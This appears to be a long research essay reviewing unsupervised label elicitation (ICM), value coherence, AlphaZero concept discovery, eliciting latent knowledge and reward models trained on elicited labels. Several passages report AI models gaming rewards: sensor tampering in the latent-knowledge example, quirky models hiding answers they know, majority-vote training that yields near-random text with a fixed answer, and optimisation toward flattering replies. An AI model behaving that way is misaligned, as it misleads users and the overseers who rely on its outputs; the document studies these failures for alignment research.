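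The researchers also trained a separate model on each person's answers. These models' error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable group. Some of that gap is unavoidable because no model can reliably predict random slips. But the least stable people also changed how much weight they gave to different facts about the patients, and in most tests the models' predictions for them got worse over time. A single model fine-tuned on everybody's answers made more errors than the individual models for both stable and unstable people.

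Many of the more stable participants instead came to rely on fewer facts about the patients and gave more weight to the one they considered most important. Keswani and colleagues offer two explanations. The participants may have grown tired and stopped reading carefully, in which case their earlier answers are a better guide to their values. Or they may have worked out what they thought, in which case the later answers are better. The researchers conclude that choices alone can't show which explanation is right, and that finding out would require asking people for their reasons.

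ICM would tend to give the later answers a higher score whichever explanation is true, because choices that depend mainly on one fact are easier to predict from each other than choices that depend on eight.

The logical rules don't handle changes of mind either. If a person prefers patient A on Monday and patient B on Friday, the two answers break the rule for comparisons, so ICM would have to discard one. Adding the date to each question would let ICM keep both, but it wouldn't determine which one should guide a decision next month.

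### Conflicts within one person's values

A person can hold two conflicting values and find both compelling, so not every contradiction in their preferences is a slip or a change of mind. A method that rewards coherence may remove such a conflict by overriding the less predictable value.

In an invented example, someone judges 20 pairs of kidney patients and gives the kidney to the patient who would gain more years of life in 17 of them. In the other three, they choose a patient who has been waiting much longer, because they think it would be unfair not to. Suppose the model gives each label that follows the years-of-life rule a probability of 0.95, and each exception 0.05. With α at 50, each exception lowers ICM's score by about 150 points, while each of the other labels lowers it by less than 3. Reversing all three exceptions would raise the score by about 440 points, but it would also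 remove the person's concern for fairness from the labels. A model that took waiting time into account would give the exceptions a higher probability, so reversing them would raise the score by less.

Holding the person's own answers fixed, as Mahbub and colleagues did with survey answers, would prevent the search from changing these three labels. It wouldn't necessarily preserve the value behind them, because the search could still label every similar case by years of life alone. If the person supplied no answers, the conflict would never enter the search.

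*Constructive Alignment* (2026), a paper on how AI systems should treat changing preferences, warns against this kind of simplification. People hold several layers of preference at once, from immediate goals to commitments that are part of their identity. According to the paper, methods that reduce these layers to a single objective favour whatever is easiest to observe or optimize.

Yet the same paper treats coherence between the layers as a worthwhile aim, and this is the best reply to the objection. People also seek coherence when they reflect, as in the reflective equilibrium that Mahbub and colleagues appeal to. *Constructive Alignment* suggests that someone whose immediate goal conflicts with a deeper commitment may need to revise the goal. On this view, an algorithm that makes a person's judgments fit together does what the person would do with more time.

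Coherence does have value, but reflection can end in ways that ICM's search can't. One participant in the study by Li and colleagues said that stealing is wrong, but that stealing bread to survive isn't immoral. Read as two labels, these statements conflict, and the obvious way to make them consistent is to change one. The participant instead drew a distinction that allowed both. A person may also decide that two values really conflict in some cases, and that giving up either would be a mistake.

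ICM could still help a person reflect if it left the decision to them. Keswani and colleagues suggest showing people where their answers to repeated questions disagree. Similarly, ICM could find the judgments that fit worst with the rest and return them to the person who made them. The kidney judge would then see the three exceptions and could explain that waiting time matters. That explanation could be added to the task description.

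## Tests on distinctions beyond human judgment

Researchers use "superhuman" for two kinds of distinction. In the first, people can name a concept but apply it badly, as when they guess whether a man or a woman wrote an anonymous blog post. In the second, a model separates cases by a distinction that nobody has a word for. Adding a criterion to the task description, such as waiting time, doesn't help with either kind. Unsupervised elicitation still has to treat them differently, because people can ask a model for a concept only if they can name it.

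### Guessing an author's gender

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on pairs of posts from the Blog Authorship Corpus, a public collection of posts by bloggers who stated their own gender. Each pair had one post by a man and one by a woman, and the model had to choose which was more likely to be the man's.

For a human baseline, the researchers used the freelance website Upwork to hire five native speakers with long experience of reading and writing. These annotators reached 60% accuracy on 100 test pairs and 53.8% on 48 training pairs, which is hardly better than guessing. The model reached 79.7% with ICM's labels, 80.5% with reference labels and 77.0% with labels from GPT-4o. The annotators' labels were perfectly consistent, but this doesn't show skill, because anyone who picks one post from each pair will always satisfy the consistency rule for comparisons.

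The human baseline is rough. With a sample of 100 pairs, the margin of error is up to ten points either way. If 60% is the average for a single annotator, and the five made their mistakes independently, a majority vote would be right 68% of the time. Wen and colleagues also don't mention a practice round with correct answers, which might have taught the annotators what to look for. These limitations probably don't explain a gap of 20 points, but "superhuman" here means more accurate than five untrained annotators.

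When Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues repeated the task, they found much less for ICM to add.

| | Wen and colleagues | Shrivastava and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompt | about 65% | about 75% |
| Prompt with reference labels | about 80% | about 78% |
| Room for improvement | about 15 points | about 3 points |

They are not sure why the figures differ, though they suspect the prompt format. One round of bootstrapping was enough to match reference labels. When they ran ICM itself, the accuracy of its labels peaked at about 65% and then gradually fell to about 60%, well below the accuracy from asking a plain question. That run used the original code, whose prompts may have lowered the accuracy.

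Llama still does far better than the annotators in the re-run, at 75% against 60%. But the model shows this advantage when simply asked, so the task is weak evidence that searching for consistent labels can bring out a hidden superhuman ability. Shrivastava and colleagues also see no strong reason to expect the simple methods they tested to bring out such abilities in much more powerful models.

The task also provides little evidence about unnamed distinctions, because everyone understands the question and the bloggers supplied the answers. The model's accuracy doesn't show whether it relies on cues that nobody has named or on ordinary ones, such as the topic or the frequency of certain words, that the annotators could have used if told about them.

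### Asking for something that has no name

Suppose a model has learned to distinguish two kinds of apology that people treat alike. A researcher who wants labels for this distinction has to describe the task in words, and the closest available question might be which apology is more sincere. ICM would then label the apologies by sincerity. If sincerity matches the unnamed distinction on 85% of the pairs, the labels are 85% accurate, but all the errors fall on the pairs where the two differ, which are the only ones people could learn something new from.

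The researcher could use an invented word instead and ask which apology is more "florp". Since the word favours no concept, the search could sort the apologies by length, by the unnamed distinction or by the reverse of either. It would return two groups with no explanation of how they differ.

Reading through the groups may not help much. In their position paper *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) warn that researchers tend to find familiar human concepts in models because they are looking for them. Their example is the "sentiment neuron", a single network unit whose activity matched the sentiment of film reviews reasonably well. The name encourages people to assume that the unit tracks what they mean by sentiment, even where it doesn't. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim would call it sentiment_M, with M for machine, as a reminder that the model's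 concept may differ systematically from the human one.

Earlier work suggests that such mismatches are common. *Asking without Telling* (2020) looked for categories in the early language models ELMo and BERT without specifying which ones. Some matched human categories, such as people in ELMo and dates in BERT. But both models split the core semantic roles, which describe who does what to whom in a sentence, into many finer groups.

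One objection is that existing words are enough, since a long description can replace a missing word. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim partly accept this, but reply that communication suffers when people have to repeat a paragraph each time they mean "house". A paragraph would be enough for ICM, because a task description can be as long as the prompt allows, but somebody has to understand the distinction well enough to describe it.

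### Chess concepts that grandmasters could learn

The best evidence that a model can have useful concepts that people lack comes from AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess only by playing against itself and became far stronger than any human. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that its network still encodes many human chess concepts. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) looked for concepts that human players don't have.

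AlphaZero chooses a move by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The researchers compared a continuation that the search preferred with one it rated lower, and recorded the network's activations at each step t, z⁺ₜ for the better line and z⁻ₜ for the worse one. They represented a concept as a vector v that satisfies

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step

so that the concept is at least as strong throughout the better line. (For a concept that the plan avoids, the inequality is reversed.) Of all such vectors, they chose the one whose entries have the smallest total size, which leaves most entries at zero. In practice the left side has to exceed the right by some margin, since otherwise a vector of zeros would win. Adding more inferior lines, which branch off at different moves, rules out more vectors.

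Most vectors found this way represent nothing useful or new, so the researchers applied two filters. One tested whether an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn the concept. They collected positions in which the same inequalities held, picked an earlier version that seldom chose the same move as the final version in them, and trained it on some of these positions. A concept passed if this training improved the earlier version's play on the remaining positions more than training on random positions did. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

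The other filter measured novelty. The researchers tried to rebuild each concept's vector from the main directions of variation in AlphaZero's games and from those in grandmasters' games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games gave the smaller error no matter how many directions they used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so about 17 of every 1,000 candidates survived both filters. Those concepts fit AlphaZero's play better than human play by this measure, but chess players may still have words for some of them.

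Four top grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, then tried to learn the surviving concepts. Each received three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They solved these puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles for the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
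| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two.

The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, and Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small. The changes for the 13 concepts were whole numbers (eight gains, three zeros and two losses) that total 11 puzzles, so the standard error must be at least about 0.3. The improvement is still probably more than chance, but the evidence is weaker than the published error implies.

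The study with grandmasters also lacked the control that the researchers used with the AI student. No grandmaster studied random AlphaZero positions, so the grandmasters may have learned to look for strange moves in general. The researchers raise this possibility but think such experienced players would be less prone to it.

One concept shows how hard these ideas are to put into words. In one of its puzzles, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, provoking a pawn move, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn move weakened Black's king enough for a later queen sacrifice to work. Another puzzle for the same concept has a quiet queen move that prepares a pawn sacrifice on the other side of the board. The researchers admit that it isn't immediately clear what the two puzzles have in common. They taught the concept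 with examples, which avoided the need for a shared language, and the grandmaster who studied it went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four.

### What could replace the result of a game

The study relied on the outcomes of chess games in two ways. AlphaZero's search ranked continuations by their likely outcome, and that ranking defined the inequalities. AlphaZero's strength also gave the grandmasters a reason to accept its moves as correct. *Unsupervised methods for concept discovery in AlphaZero*, a post on the forum LessWrong, links the study to Burns's argument that unsupervised concept discovery should scale to superhuman systems. But the method is unsupervised only in that it uses no human labels. Unlike ICM, it still has game outcomes to guide it.

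If people tested a new moral distinction by acting on it and seeing what happened, they would still have to decide whether the results were good. That decision requires the kind of judgment that the distinction was supposed to improve.

Another possible test is to have people study a few of a model's examples and see whether they can sort new cases as the model does. If they can, the distinction is at least learnable. But people can also learn prejudices, and a rule that ranks people by their accent could pass both of the filters used in the chess study. There would be no outcome like lost games to count as evidence against it.

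The most plausible substitute is what people think of a distinction once they have learned it. English had no common term for sexual harassment until the 1970s. Once people had the term, they could recognise cases in their own lives and argue about what should count. Many came to believe that behaviour others had dismissed as a nuisance was wrong. Their agreement supported the concept in a way that consistent labels would not have, because the people affected could have rejected it.

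This test is slow, and people who have learned the same distinction may still disagree about its importance. A persuasive model might also convince people to accept a distinction that doesn't deserve it. People must understand a concept before they can accept or reject it, so the test depends on translating the model's concepts into human terms.

### Translating between two sets of concepts

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a version of the translation problem. A model predicts what cameras will show, and a planning program uses the predictions to find actions whose results look good. Some of these actions would tamper with the cameras, so the picture would look fine whatever had happened. The prediction model may contain information about the tampering, but it outputs only pictures. The problem is to get it to answer questions about what happened. ARC,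 the research group that published the report, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) restates the report's distinction between a "direct translator", which answers such questions by reporting what the model internally represents, and a "human simulator", which reports what a human judge would conclude from limited evidence. Both give the same answers wherever people judge correctly, so training on questions that people can check doesn't separate them.

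A base model starts close to a human simulator, because it has learned to predict what people write. The author-gender task shows that the model still isn't limited to readers' guesses. Web pages often identify their authors, so a model that predicts text well has to learn something about how men and women actually write. But no text gives the answer for a distinction that people have never drawn.

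A little algebra shows why translation into human concepts can leave such a distinction out. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) represents a translation as a linear map Ψ that turns the strengths of a model's features into the strengths of a human's. Suppose a model tracks two features of a broken promise, with strengths a and b, and the human concept of betrayal is their sum:

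betrayal = a + b

A promise with a = 2 and b = 0 and another with a = 0 and b = 2 are then equally serious betrayals. The model distinguishes them, but the translation gives both the value 2. A perfect translation of this kind gives people accurate answers about betrayal but doesn't show them that there are two kinds.

The same paper shows that examples a person understands can by themselves remove ambiguity if their features vary enough. In the betrayal example, one promise with only a and another with only b would determine both weights, while any number of promises in which a and b are equal would determine only the sum of the weights.

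Honest answers are hard to guarantee even when a model and its developers share the same concepts. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) assumes that they agree on the variables that describe the world and that every question refers clearly to one of them. It proves that a training strategy that doesn't favour some robustly capable agents over others can't guarantee an honest one, even if every evaluation during training is correct. The proof doesn't show that training usually fails. The paper leaves mismatched concepts to future work.

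### Concepts a probe can find and concepts a model can apply

A concept can be present in a model's activations without affecting its answers. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* showed this in models trained to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Linear probes, especially in the middle layers, could usually still decode the correct answer from the activations, regardless of what the model answered.

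ICM scores labels by the probabilities the model gives to "True" and "False", so it can't use a concept that can be decoded from the model's activations but doesn't affect its outputs. If every prompt contained "Bob", ICM would probably return the systematic errors that "Bob" triggers, because those errors are predictable from one another. CCS reads activations, so it might do better if it found the right direction among the many that give a low loss.

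Finding a concept with a probe also doesn't show that the model uses it. To show that, researchers have to change the model's activations and see whether its behaviour changes. A preprint of the AlphaZero study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), reports that amplifying a concept's vector shifts AlphaZero's moves towards that concept, which is good evidence that AlphaZero uses it.

Human concepts may be easiest to find in the parts of a model that contribute least to its performance. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a chess model that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy. In the deeper layers, which drive its stronger play, accuracy fell to between 50 and 65%. The researchers conclude that the deeper layers drift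 towards alien representations. But the concepts might survive there in a form that is harder to read, so the drop alone doesn't show that the model stops using them.

ICM may be unable to elicit a concept even if the model uses it, because ICM needs a prompt whose wording makes the probabilities of "True" and "False" depend on that concept. AlphaZero uses its concepts to choose moves but can't answer questions about them. Similarly, a language model could use a distinction to predict the next word and still be unable to apply it when prompted to.

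Recent work from Anthropic is relevant to this requirement. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model can report some of its representations and use them in deliberate reasoning. According to MindBlog's summary, *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), most of the model's processing stays outside this set. To find the reportable concepts, the researchers built a tool called the Jacobian lens, which measures how much each activation affects the model's eventual output, averaged over many contexts. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) places these representations in a band of intermediate layers.

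If this account is right, ICM should work better for concepts inside the reportable set than for those a probe finds elsewhere. Researchers could test this by choosing concepts that a supervised probe detects equally well, measuring each with the lens, and comparing ICM's accuracy across them. The lens would help less in finding unnamed concepts, because it identifies representations that the model is ready to put into words. A distinction without a word could influence many outputs without being tied to any particular one.

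### Giving the model a new word

If no wording exists for a concept, researchers can try to create one. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) added new words to the vocabulary of Gemma 3 4B, a small Google chat model. A language model represents each word or word fragment as a list of numbers called an embedding, and the researchers trained only the embeddings of the new words. Each training example consisted of a question, the request "Give me a ___ answer" with the new word in the gap, and a response that showed the wanted concept.

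The experiment covered seven simple concepts, such as single-sentence answers, flattery and wrong answers, with 2,100 examples for each. On average, the new word closed 92% of the gap between the model's usual responses and the training examples. Putting ten examples in the prompt worked much less well with this model.

The researchers then asked the model what the new words meant. To check its descriptions, they put each one in the prompt in place of the word and measured the effect. The longer descriptions closed 83% of the gap on average, but they sometimes failed to capture what the word did. For a word that made the model say "like" very often, the word itself closed the whole gap, while the description closed only 32%.

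Some of the model's synonyms work on models but would mislead a human reader. Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for the word that meant single-sentence answers. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median response of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger Google model, from 37 sentences to 4. The two models evidently share an association that English speakers don't have.

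A new word could in principle fill the gap in ICM's task description, as in "Apology A is more ___ than apology B". Nobody appears to have tried this. Training the word requires examples already sorted by the concept, but ICM was supposed to do that sorting. The AlphaZero study suggests a way around this problem. Researchers could find a direction in a language model's activations, train the word on the texts that score highest and lowest on it, and have ICM use the word to label other texts. If ICM's labels matched the direction's scores on texts not used in training, the model would have learned to apply a concept that could previously only be decoded from its activations.

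Nearly all the concepts tested so far have ordinary names. The closest to an exception is a word for responses to which a stronger Gemini model would assign a higher probability, and even that concept can be described in a phrase. The position paper by Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim also describes a word for what a model itself rates as a good response, which they used to see what kinds of response the model favours.

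They expect the need for such words to grow, because systems that surpass people will form concepts further from ours. The opposing view is that larger models will converge on human concepts as they learn from more data. AlphaZero supports the first view only in part, because it learned without any human games. Language models learn mostly from human writing, so they are more likely to share our categories. It is still unknown how many useful distinctions they make that people don't.

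Even if a new word works on the model, people would still have to understand it. Wen and colleagues say that humans need to check whether a model interprets a written principle as intended, and if the principle contains an invented word, they would have to learn that word first. The grandmasters' test could be adapted for this. People would study examples of the new distinction, sort unseen cases, and compare their answers with the model's. Where the answers differed, they could ask whether they had misunderstood the word or the model was applying it too broadly.

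## Reward models and reinforcement learning on elicited labels

A reward model trained on a wrong label can repeat the mistake on every reply that resembles the mislabelled one. Reinforcement learning then trains an assistant to produce more of whatever the reward model scores highly.

Label errors do more damage when they follow a pattern. Suppose 500 of 5,000 comparisons between chatbot replies have the wrong label. If the errors are random, the reward model's best estimate for a clear case is that the better reply wins 90% of the time, so it still ranks the replies correctly. If all 500 errors favour a reply that sounds certain over one that admits doubt, the reward model can learn to reward certainty, and the assistant will learn to sound certain, even though the labels are still 90% accurate. ICM's errors are more likely to follow a pattern because it searches for labels that the language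 model can predict from one another.

### Labelling long conversations

Wen and colleagues use the fine-tuning variant of ICM for conversations that are too long to fit together in one prompt. In this variant, each copy of the model relabels the part of the data it was not trained on. With 5,000 examples split into ten parts, ten copies would each train on 4,500 labels and relabel the other 500. Predicting each label from all the others, as the original formula requires, would take 5,000 copies.

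Unlike the original, the variant never computes the score U(D), so it has no step that rejects changes that lower the score. It also starts with the model's zero-shot labels for the whole dataset. Wen and colleagues found that starting this way often trapped the basic search in a poor labelling.

Taken literally, the published steps end each round by training the model on all the merged labels and start the next round's copies from that model. From the second round on, each copy has already been trained on the labels it is supposed to predict independently, so a wrong label could survive because the copy has memorized it. Starting every copy from the original base model would prevent this.

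### Two Claude assistants

Wen and colleagues used the variant to train an assistant from Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. They had the pretrained model label 5,000 comparisons under the description "Output A is more helpful, harmless, and honest than Output B", and trained a reward model on those labels. They trained a second reward model on human labels of the quality Anthropic uses for its products. They then used each reward model to train a separate assistant for 250,000 episodes of mathematics, coding and instruction-following. In each episode, the assistant answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and training adjusts the assistant's weights.

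The January 2026 version of the paper reports this run. Wen and colleagues described a different run in June 2025 and made a stronger claim.

| | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Claude 4 Sonnet |
| Model that produced the labels | Claude 3 Haiku | Claude 4 Sonnet |
| Labelled comparisons | 6,000 from ICM, extended to nearly 400,000 by a first reward model | 5,000 |
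| Accuracy of the ICM reward model | 75.0%, against 72.2% with human labels | 79%, lower than with human labels |
| Training episodes | 20,000 | 250,000 |
| Judge | Reward model behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Reward model behind Claude 4 Opus |
| Result against the human-supervised assistant | Won 60% of comparisons | Equal on average |

The accuracy figures come from RewardBench, a public test of whether a reward model gives the better of two replies the higher score.

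The 60% win rate in the first column is a modest lead. The released version of Claude 3.5 Haiku won 92% of comparisons against the same human-supervised assistant. On the chess rating scale, 60% corresponds to a lead of about 70 points and 92% to about 424, so the lead from ICM's labels was roughly a sixth of the released version's. Wen and colleagues attribute the rest to longer training, much more data and a better reward model.

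In January, the assistant trained on ICM's labels scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code. Wen and colleagues suspect that the human labels were especially good for mathematics and code, where answers are clearly right or wrong. Their tests of the reward models partly support this. On two hard sections of RewardBench, one about chat and one about mathematics, most of the reward models scored near chance, but the Claude 4 Sonnet model trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66%, so those labels taught it something that ICM's search did not elicit.

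ICM has a clearer advantage when human labels are scarce. Reward models trained on 5,000 ICM-labeled comparisons outperformed those trained on 512 human labels by 6% for Claude 4 Sonnet and 15.2% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the human-supervised models also had 5,000 labels, ICM was still slightly ahead for Haiku but behind for Sonnet. Wen and colleagues expect unsupervised methods to outperform human supervision again once models far surpass people at the task. In this comparison, however, ICM compared less favorably with human labels on the more capable model.

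Measured by the judge's scores, the assistant learned about 2.5 times as fast from the ICM reward model on both ordinary and hard chat prompts. This is puzzling because that reward model was apparently near chance on the hard chat comparisons. Perhaps an assistant's replies early in training differ so much in quality that even a crude reward model can rank them. The ICM reward model and the judge may also favour the same style.

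### What the company's judge can show

In both runs, the judge was a reward model that Anthropic had built for one of its released assistants. A high score from such a judge is good evidence of general quality, because confused, evasive or plainly false replies should lose points, but it is much weaker evidence about contested values.

The task description used the word "harmless", which people interpret differently. Suppose someone who plans to take ecstasy at a festival asks how to lower the risk. One reply explains how to get the pill tested, how to avoid overheating and when to call for help. The other urges the person not to take the drug and leaves out the details. Some people would call the frank reply more harmless because it might prevent a death. Others would choose the refusal because frank advice makes drug use seem normal. If the judge, Anthropic's reward model, scores the frank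 reply higher, an assistant that writes frank replies will do well. This shows that the assistant's replies about drugs match the reward model's scoring, but not that the people on either side would accept that scoring.

The judge isn't fully independent either. It presumably started from one of Anthropic's pretrained models, as did the model that labelled the comparisons, so both may have picked up the same reading of "harmless" from similar text. The judge may also be biased the other way, toward the rival assistant, because it probably learned from human labels like those used to train that assistant. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell which effect is larger.

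An average win rate would hide a difference in values even if the judge were perfect. If 3% of the test prompts concern contested questions, an assistant could lose on every one of them, win 51.5% of the rest, and still win about half of all comparisons. A better test would choose prompts on which people disagree, use judges from each side, and report each side's verdicts separately.

### A reward model for moral judgments

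Alizadeh and colleagues repeated the procedure with moral judgments from the Commonsense Norm Bank. They had ICM label 4,000 examples and trained a first reward model, based on Mistral 7B, on those labels. They then used this model to label the rest of the roughly 199,000 examples and trained the final reward model on all of them. Its accuracy on unseen judgments was between 71.3% and 75.4%, close to that of a reward model trained on human labels.

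This is lower than the accuracy of ICM's own labels, which was at least 81% on a sample of the same collection. The first reward model supplied about 98% of the final training labels, so its mistakes may account for much of the drop in accuracy. More data could not correct those mistakes, because the same model produced all the additional labels.

The researchers then trained two assistants for 10,000 episodes, one with each reward model. The assistant trained with ICM's reward model won 71.7% of the comparisons, but the paper doesn't name the judge. If the judge was ICM's reward model, the result mainly shows that training raised the score it was meant to raise. The result is remarkable if the judge was the human-supervised reward model, because the losing assistant was trained to score well on that model. People or a separate model would have been the most informative judges.

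It is also unclear what the assistants learned to do. The Norm Bank task is to judge whether single claims are true, whereas the reward model was supposed to pick the more morally reasonable of two replies. Alizadeh and colleagues don't explain how they turned one task into the other or say which prompts the assistants answered. The 71.7% is therefore weak evidence that ICM can train a more moral assistant.

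### Rewards from a model's own agreement

In all these runs, the researchers finished the reward model before they trained the assistant. Other studies let a model generate its own reward while it trains. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model answer each problem 32 times. An answer earned a reward of 1 if it matched the most common answer and 0 otherwise, whether or not it was correct.

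At first this worked nearly as well as rewarding correct answers, and accuracy on unseen competition problems peaked at roughly double its starting level. But on the hardest training set, which had about 17,000 problems, accuracy began to fall after 400 to 600 steps, while training with correct answers continued to help. As accuracy collapsed, the model's reward suddenly rose. The model had learned to write almost random text followed by the same final answer to nearly every problem, which earns the maximum reward because all 32 answers agree.

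A model can keep its knowledge when this happens. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a small model trained on science questions with a majority-vote reward. When asked how much sucrose a solution needed, the model correctly calculated 68.4 grams but gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a question about a spinning wheel, and both answers earned the full reward.

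Other studies found milder versions of the same problem. In *From the Inside Out* (2026), majority-vote rewards increased agreement among a model's answers much faster than rewards for correct answers did, but accuracy did not rise to match. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* compared five rewards based on agreement or confidence, and training collapsed after about 1,000 steps even in the most stable settings.

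The paper also explains why. Let p be the probability that the model gives its most common answer, and let β be the strength of a penalty for moving away from the current model. If training fully optimised the reward before the next vote, the new probability p′ would satisfy

p′ / (1 − p′) = e^(1/β) × p / (1 − p)

Each round multiplies the odds of the leading answer by the same factor, whether or not that answer is correct. With β = 1, an answer that starts at 40% would rise to 64%, 83% and then 93%. Real training moves only part of the way in each step, but in the same direction as long as the same answer leads. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves a similar result, and *The Race Is Decided Early!* (2026) describes the process as a race between the leading answers.

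This sharpening helps on an arithmetic problem whenever the model's most common answer is right, but on a contested question it does harm whichever answer is most common. For example, a model that answers a question about ecstasy frankly in 55% of its attempts and refuses in 45% reflects a real disagreement. Training it on its own majority answer would remove almost all the refusals.

### When wrong votes do little harm

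Training a model on wrong answers can still improve its answers to other problems. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* describes training a model separately on each of six problems for which the highest-rewarded answer was usually wrong. Each time, the model began to solve two other problems that it had got wrong before. Its most confident answers to those two problems were already mostly right, so becoming more confident in general helped.

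*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) examines when a majority vote can replace a check against correct answers. It focuses on whether the errors across a batch of problems have a shared component. Errors that push the model in different directions largely cancel out, whereas a shared component accumulates. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) likewise traces collapse to changes that many problems have in common, and finds that collapse becomes more likely with larger training sets. This is a problem for elicited values, because if a model reads "harmless" as "avoids the subject", the error pushes it in the same direction on questions about drugs, sex, religion and death.

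Several remedies for this collapse work in mathematics. Shafayat and colleagues used a held-out 1% of their problems, with correct answers, to decide when to stop training. Training on the easiest third of the problems also delayed the collapse, as did taking all the majority votes from the original model before training. *Co-rewarding* (2025) kept training stable by comparing a model's answers to a question with its answers to a rephrased version.

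Some of these remedies work better for values than others. ICM's reward models already use labels produced before reinforcement learning, which should prevent the runaway agreement that Shafayat and colleagues saw. Rephrasing would not help much, because a model that interprets "harmless" too cautiously will probably do so however the user words the question. Stopping training at the right time requires a set of trusted answers, and for a contested value somebody has to decide whose answers to trust.

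### Why optimisation finds the errors

Fixing the labels in advance doesn't remove their errors, and reinforcement learning is very good at finding them. Suppose an assistant starts with probability π₀(y) of giving reply y, and the reward model scores that reply r(y). Developers usually penalise the assistant for moving too far from where it started, with strength β. The best possible assistant under this objective gives each reply with a probability proportional to

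π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β)

Reinforcement learning can make rare replies common if their scores are high enough. Suppose a reward model gives the same, correct score to 99% of an assistant's replies, but scores the other 1%, which flatter the user, 5 points too high.

| Strength of the penalty, β | Share of flattering replies after training |
|---|---|
| 5 | 3% |
| 2 | 11% |
| 1 | 60% |
| 0.5 | Over 99% |

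The reward model would have been 99% accurate in a test on the assistant's original replies. Training changes which replies the assistant writes, so that figure is weak evidence of the reward model's accuracy on later replies.

The errors that training produces depend on how developers define the reward. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* reports two examples. Rewarding the probability of the whole reply made the model's replies very short, because every extra word lowers that probability. Rewarding low average uncertainty per word made the model repeat itself, because repeated text is easy to predict.

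Hand-written rewards have the same weakness. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a model earned separate points for searching, giving citations and following a format. It learned to collect those points, and the share of its answers that exactly matched the correct one fell from 26.8% to 19.9% while the reward stayed high. The developers noticed because they had correct answers to compare with the model's. They could not have tracked a decline in fairness or honesty this way unless people had agreed on how to measure it.

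### Whether overconfident rewards matter

In the online discussion of ICM, a commenter worried that an overconfident reward model would make an assistant much more likely to exploit the reward model's errors. Fabien Roger disagreed, arguing that the problem usually comes from a reward model that ranks bad replies above good ones, and that multiplying all its scores by a constant doesn't change the ranking.

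The commenter answered that training should avoid replies with high but uncertain scores, for example by subtracting points for uncertainty. This would require reliable confidence estimates, which need at least a few correct labels for calibration. Roger accepted that this could matter, but thought it much less important than preventing a strong preference for very bad replies. He predicted that rescaling confidence would not have stopped OpenAI from building sycophantic models.

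The formula above supports Roger on the narrow point. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, so a developer can undo it by doubling the penalty. (The faster learning in the Claude 4 Sonnet run might partly reflect larger gaps between scores, unless the training procedure rescaled them.)

The commenter's objection is stronger when the overconfidence is uneven. Suppose 55% of people prefer the frank reply about ecstasy to the alternative, and an assistant initially gives each reply half the time. A reward model that matches this split would score the frank reply 0.2 points above the other, and with β = 1 the trained assistant would give it 55% of the time. A reward model that is 95% confident would rank the replies in the same order but score the frank one 2.9 points above the other, and the trained assistant would give it 95% of the time.

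Confidence therefore matters little when one reply is simply better, but it matters a lot when deciding how much weight to give a minority view. Canavan and colleagues found this kind of overconfidence on political value claims, and rescaling cannot correct it.

### Who decides what "harmless" means

Wen and colleagues suggest keeping some human control over values by combining ICM with constitutional AI, a method in which developers write principles and a model judges replies by them. For each set of principles, ICM would label which of two replies follows it better, and the labels would be used to train a reward model and then an assistant. People would still have to check that the model applies the principles as intended. The published runs did not test this division of labour, since their only principle was a sentence with three adjectives.

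The proposal is most persuasive when people know what they want but can't label every case. The developers could define "harmless" as reducing the risk of injury, even when this requires frank advice about something illegal. That definition settles the ecstasy question. A capable base model has been trained on a lot of text about drug safety, and could apply the definition to thousands of cases that no group of raters would have time to study. Anyone who disagrees with the definition can read it and argue for a different one.

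With ordinary human labels, a rater who sees only the word "harmless" also has to decide what it means, and may not notice doing so. After 5,000 comparisons, the reward model has learned the raters' interpretations, but nobody has written them down. On this view, the problem of contested words exists without ICM, but ICM makes developers face it at the start, when they write the task description.

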